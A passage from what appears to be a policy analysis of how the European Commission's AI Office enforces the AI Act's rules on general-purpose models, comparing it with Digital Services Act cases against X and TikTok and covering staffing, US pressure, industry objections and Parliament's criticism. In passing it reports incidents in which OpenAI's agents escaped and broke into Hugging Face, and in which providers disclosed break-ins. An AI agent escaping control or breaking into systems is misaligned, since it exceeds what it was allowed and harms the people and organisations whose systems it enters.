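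Technical evaluations put the most strain on staffing. If each one occupied eight specialists for three months, a unit of 36 could run four at a time, leaving four people to read incident reports, check notifications and answer other enquiries. Contractors and members of the scientific panel can help with the testing, but officials would still have to decide what to test, negotiate access and defend the results in court.

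### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The nearest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against very large online platforms and search engines. The same department, DG CONNECT, is responsible for both that law and the AI Act, and enforcement follows similar steps, from requests for information to fines.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules on models |
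|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | Late August 2023, for the first large platforms | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, to X | 24 August 2026 |
| First formal case | 18 December 2023, against X | None announced by early December 2026 |
| First preliminary findings | July 2024, to X | None announced |
| First binding commitments | August 2024, from TikTok | None announced |
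| First fine | December 2025, €120 million, against X | None announced |

The AI Office sent its first requests after about three weeks, compared with seven weeks under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened its case against X less than four months after that law began to apply to large platforms, but the AI Office had not opened a case by the same point, in late November.

The fine against X also suggests which breaches the Commission can punish first. It concerned a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Officials could see much of this from outside the company. When the Commission imposed the fine, it was still investigating the harder question of whether X did enough about illegal content and manipulation. If AI cases followed the same pattern, the Commission would fine providers early for a missing summary of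 training data or a false answer to its questions, and cases about inadequate safety work would take longer.

TikTok's case went faster. In April 2024 the Commission challenged TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. In August, about 100 days after the case began, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission imposed no fine.

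An AI company might respond to a similar threat, especially shortly before a release. But the Commission had an express power to impose interim measures on TikTok, whereas its power to impose them on a model provider is open to challenge. And TikTok had to give up only one feature, while removing a dangerous ability from a model may be technically difficult and may affect other things the model does.

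The Digital Services Act team also had advantages that the AI Office lacks. According to Lawfare, it had a larger staff and experience of competition cases. By early 2025 the Commission had well over 100 people working on the Act and planned to reach about 200 by the end of the year. Large platforms help pay for these staff through an annual supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Providers of AI models pay no such fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the general EU budget.

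The two teams may be able to share some work, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarised in October, considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. The AI Act is still needed for the way OpenAI builds and trains the model. She recommends that the teams connect their risk assessments, though this is harder because they need the company's consent to share information with each other.

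### Objections from Washington

The US government has objected to EU digital rules for years, and its threats have become more specific. After the fine against X in December 2025, it imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and on four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation. The same month, US trade officials threatened restrictions or fees on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Soares reported that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

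The US government's best argument is that the EU has few frontier developers of its own, so its officials can impose strict rules knowing that companies elsewhere will do most of the work of complying and pay most of the fines. Those fines depend on worldwide turnover, including sales to Americans, who had no say in the law. The Trump administration also opposes international AI regulation because it believes such rules hold back innovation.

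The EU can answer that the rules apply only to providers that choose to sell in its market, and that they also cover Mistral and Chinese companies. The US government itself intervened more abruptly in June than the Commission has, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most advanced models.

There is no public evidence that American pressure has stopped a case under the AI Act. The fines against X and Google suggest that the Commission will act despite threats, though it may choose its timing carefully. Uuk summarised a Financial Times report in November that EU officials hoped Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make a global agreement on AI easier. A Democratic Congress would help less against retaliation, since the president can restrict visas and impose some trade measures without Congress's approval.

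### Industry's concerns

Companies object mainly to the burden of the rules and to the risk that Europeans will get new models late. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. That same July, more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules on models.

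The strongest version of this complaint is about customers more than developers. If leading companies replace their models every few months, a three-month delay could leave a European software firm with older tools than its competitors outside Europe. The firm would lose business even if the provider eventually complied at little cost.

It is hard to tell how much the AI Act would delay model releases. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, but that was before the duties on models applied, and its dispute with European regulators was largely about using personal data for training. Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the more plausible source of delay is uncertainty. A cautious company may hold back a model if it can't predict what the AI Office will consider adequate testing. Clearer guidance and a few published decisions would help.

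The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more.

Not all smaller companies want lighter enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms in Europe, criticised the EU for its "silence" after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

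### Calls for firmer action in Parliament

On 18 May five members of the European Parliament from several political groups, including Benifei and Voss, wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks. In the autumn Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He is an ally of von der Leyen and belongs to the same German party, which makes his criticism harder for the Commission to dismiss as opposition politics.

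When OpenAI's agents escaped, the company told the Commission before it published a blog post about the incident. Benifei's complaint in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" therefore describes what Parliament knew better than what the Commission knew. Under confidential supervision, elected politicians may hear about incidents from the companies first, and then they cannot judge whether the AI Office is doing its job.

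The best argument for acting early is that providers are still learning which breaches will go unpunished. The researchers and civil society groups who wrote to the Commission before August argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. If a provider sees that a late report or a thin risk assessment has no consequences, it has little reason to spend more on the next one.

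Parliament has some influence over the staffing problem because it decides the annual EU budget with the member states. Members who want a stronger AI Office can vote for the 38 posts, but they can't make the Commission fill them quickly.

### The Commission's case for dialogue

The Commission prefers "constructive dialogue" partly because it lacks staff. An engineer at a provider can explain in an afternoon what an official might need weeks to work out from documents. Once the Commission opens a formal case, the provider's lawyers will check every answer, and engineers may stop speaking freely. Dialogue also lets the AI Office raise a problem while a model is still in development, when the problem is easiest to fix but the Office's formal powers are weakest.

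OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the Commission about their break-ins, which gives this view some support. But The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The documents the two companies volunteered about the break-ins were also insufficient.

Dialogue works best when the provider believes refusing would lead to something worse. An office with 36 or 40 safety specialists can probably make that threat credible to two or three providers at a time, if it chooses its cases well. The six months that Touzet considers decisive end on 2 February 2027, before most of the planned recruits are likely to have started work.
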